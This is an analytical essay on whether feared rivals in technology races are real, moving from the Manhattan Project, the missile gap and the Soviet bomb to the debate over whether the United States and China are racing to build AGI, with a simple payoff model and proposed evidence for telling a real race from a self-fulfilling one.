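Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to call for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. They argue that better intelligence could have reduced the need for it, freed resources for the rest of the war and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. The point about delay is stronger than the one about resources, because the project took only 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, a small price for insurance against even a low chance of a Nazi monopoly. Better intelligence also might not have settled the matter, since Hitler could have changed his mind about building a bomb.

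### Four missiles

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to another continent. Many American experts and politicians came to believe in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 such missiles in place by mid-1961.

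The Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Belfield and Ruhl take the Soviet number from the former presidential adviser Daniel Ellsberg, who cited a 1961 intelligence estimate. The American army and navy had doubted the high estimates of Soviet missiles, but officials sidelined their objections and kept the true figures secret for years.

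Many people gained from the error. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap, and the air force and its suppliers got a much larger missile programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained, because he seemed stronger than he was. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An actor that tries to frighten others into caution may cause them to race instead.

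Unlike the Manhattan Project's founders, the believers in the missile gap had colleagues who correctly disagreed with them at the time, which makes their mistake harder to excuse. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the sprint also had a lasting effect, because it hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

### A rival that was real

The Soviet atomic bomb is the counter-example, because the feared rival really was building one. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. Soviet spies were already reporting the same thing. Stalin started a small programme during the war and turned it into a crash effort after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

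This time the Americans underestimated their rival. In 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. An American official who had learned from the German case to distrust every alarm would have been badly wrong.

The Soviet Union did race to build a bomb, but partly because the United States had raced first. Belfield and Ruhl say that the Soviet Union had no serious bomb programme during the war, and that without the American sprint it could not have stolen the secrets that let it build a bomb so quickly. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb eventually whatever the United States did.

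These cases can't show how often feared rivals turn out to be real, because writers pick examples that support their view, such as the missile gap to warn against racing or the Soviet bomb to argue for it. Belfield and Ruhl themselves say that not all sprints are mistaken.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

People who think the United States is racing China now use the Manhattan Project as a model. In *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

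One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report also confused the chatbot ChatGPT with the models behind it. Lovely objected that the commission proposed a wartime effort without showing that there was an opponent, though he did not conclude that China wasn't racing.

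Similar claims had been around for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer lists others who stood to gain from the idea of a race, including defence contractors, data centre investors and companies that opposed regulation.

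A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, though. The air force stood to gain from warning of a missile gap, but it would have had the same interest if the gap had been real. Such an interest is a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't come from the people who benefit.

### Is China racing?

Whether a rival has been racing depends partly on what the race is for. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman distinguish between seeking a general technological lead and racing to build superintelligence, and argue that the United States can do the first without the second. The same distinction applies to China. Its 2017 plan set out to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so it is clearly competing, but it is much less clear whether it is also in a hurry to build AGI or superintelligence.

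In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. They add that the present competition lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

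Transformer gives the most detailed account of what China has done. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its new Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project. Chinese companies also have far less to spend than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

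Another possibility is that China has chosen to follow. According to a comment by the writer Gwern that Lovely reprints, the investor and physicist Steve Hsu came back from meetings in China in 2024 with the impression that officials were content to let Americans take the risks and to catch up a few years later. This was surprising from Hsu, who had long been hawkish about China. Waiting is also what Chamley and Gale's model would suggest for an actor that can learn from others' investment and loses little by the delay.

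Much of this case comes from the same small group of people. The Transformer article is based on research its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length another passage arguing that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Counting each of these as a separate judgement would be the same mistake people make in long cascades.

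The evidence on the other side is more scattered. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and wants an arms-control agreement to slow the second. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has started racing, but they also want the two countries to cooperate on safety.

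A lack of public plans is weak evidence that a rival isn't racing. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people without any public plans. A large state AI project would need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders might notice, but they could mistake it for ordinary commercial data centres.

The table sets out what the two governments have said and done, mostly in 2026.

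| Government | Fits a race to AGI | Fits a looser competition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The White House's legislative framework in March called for "global AI dominance"; in June Trump signed an order that made government review of powerful new models voluntary; in September he said that whoever wins AI wins | It let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions; a White House adviser called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction; in spring it was reportedly considering official AI talks with China |
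| China | The Five-Year Plan mentions general AI; Beijing later drafted export controls on AI technology | The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI; the government has not centralised computing power |

The export controls may be the most important change. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. The same research organisation now says the draft controls may signal a shift in Beijing's long support for models that anyone can download. Technology controls are one of the signs that Rendall and colleagues said were missing. But a government might also restrict exports to protect its companies' trade secrets or to gain leverage in negotiations.

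American policy is hard to describe as a consistent race either. If the government believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, it would be unlikely to sell advanced chips to its rival. Some American officials define winning as getting the world to use American technology, and selling chips to China makes sense for that goal. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but Lawfare argues that the space race had a clear endpoint, a moon landing, and AI does not. If nobody can win outright, a country that falls behind can still catch up, and it has less to fear from being second.

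On balance, the public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies want AGI. It does not show the kind of state-led race to superintelligence that the commission wanted to enter, though it does not rule one out.

### Why rivals are hard to read

Software is harder to check than four missiles at one site, which analysts can easily count in a satellite photograph. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fairly easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to match something that may not be possible.

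Outsiders can misjudge even the most closely watched companies. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had corrected a similar published claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet the year before, saying that the model did not belong in the 10^26 class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison 2025).

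A competitor that overestimated these figures might have thought it needed much bigger training runs to keep up. The error may matter less for data centres, because Anthropic also says that computing remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies use a lot of it for experiments and producing training data, so their total use can be large even when the final training run is small.

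Outsiders could also have underestimated Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published data of a kind that he says AI companies rarely share, including data on three models that Anthropic had not released. On the company's own capability index, the strongest of these scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. The difference is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Outsiders who judged Anthropic by its products would therefore have thought it was further behind than it was, even though its supposed computing would have led them to overestimate its spending.

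Competition gives companies a reason to withhold information about their work. The research organisation METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was also unsure how to interpret much of what it saw, so even full access might not have shown what was happening.

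In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies, and proposes regularly publishing figures on how it divides its computing and how much of its research AI does. Such figures would help rivals judge one another, but counting chips may not be enough to check an agreement between countries. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that if frontier models need little computing, somebody could train one on hardware that no inspector is watching. A reply points out that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used much more.

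### How a false belief can come true

In the example of the two companies, a false alarm left the first company only 5 worse off, because the rival still stayed out. But once the rival saw the first company building, it would do better to build too, ending with 60 instead of 50. Each company would then end with 60 instead of the 100 it had when neither built, so the false alarm would have left the first company 40 worse off.

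This greatly changes how sure the company should be before it starts. Suppose that the rival either is building already or will build only in response. If the company builds, it ends with 60 in both cases. If it stays out, it ends with 50 if the rival was already building and 100 if not. With a chance p that the rival was already building, staying out is worth

50p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 50p

which is less than 60 only if p is above 80 per cent. When the company ignored the rival's response, a chance of one in three was enough. If it could also see the rival start and catch up in time, it would never need to go first, because it would get 60 at worst by waiting.

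Those who raised the alarm may then seem to have been right all along. In the decade after the imaginary missile gap, the United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main intercontinental type. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up gave Soviet leaders a reason to catch up, but so did their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they might have built the missiles even without the American build-up.

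This differs from the spread of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, where both sides arm before either has seen the other do anything. Here one side acts first on a false belief, and the other responds to that side's real actions.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that it already is. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained about the opening of the American AI Action Plan, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that American talk of a race could weaken the position of those people. Government plans might not show this effect, because the people who lose the argument stop being heard.

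Restrictions can have the same effect as words. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes how China answered American limits on technology exports by restricting its own exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need. This was a move in a trade dispute, and it doesn't show that either side was racing to AGI.

A false belief that a rival is racing can do harm even if the rival never responds. CNAS warned that armies may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems if they think they are in a race. Gwern asks what a country that raced alone would do after it won. Its success would prove to everyone else that AGI was possible, and they would start racing for their own, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

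### How to tell the two kinds of race apart

Once both sides are racing, their spending looks the same whether the race was real from the start or began with a mistake. The order of events and the response to changes are better evidence of which happened.

| Evidence | If the rival was already racing | If the belief created the race |
|---|---|---|
| When the rival committed its money and people | Before it could have known about the other side's effort | After the other side's effort became known |
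| Reasons in the rival's internal records | Its own aims for the technology | The other side's programme or threats |
| The other side speeds up for political reasons | The rival changes its plans little | The rival speeds up too |
| The other side visibly slows down | The rival carries on | The rival slows down as well, perhaps after a delay |

The changes have to come from something other than the technology. Chinese companies might have sped up after ChatGPT because it showed what a chatbot could do, even if they had no fear of the United States. The commission's proposal in November 2024 is a better example, because it revealed what some Americans wanted to do but not whether AGI was possible. If Chinese records someday show that officials approved a crash programme because of the proposal, the belief in a race will have helped create it. But if they show a large secret project from 2022,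 Helberg was right, even though his commission offered no evidence.

American restrictions on chip exports, which began in October 2022, are a less useful test. They showed hostility, but they also cut off supplies, so China had good reason to invest in its own chips even if it had no interest in AGI.

A slowdown by one company is the most direct test, and Anthropic has just begun a small one. According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. If competitors postpone their own training runs, and no technical problem explains it, that would suggest they had been racing partly because Anthropic was. If they don't, they may have been racing for their own reasons, or they may think six weeks is too short to respond to.
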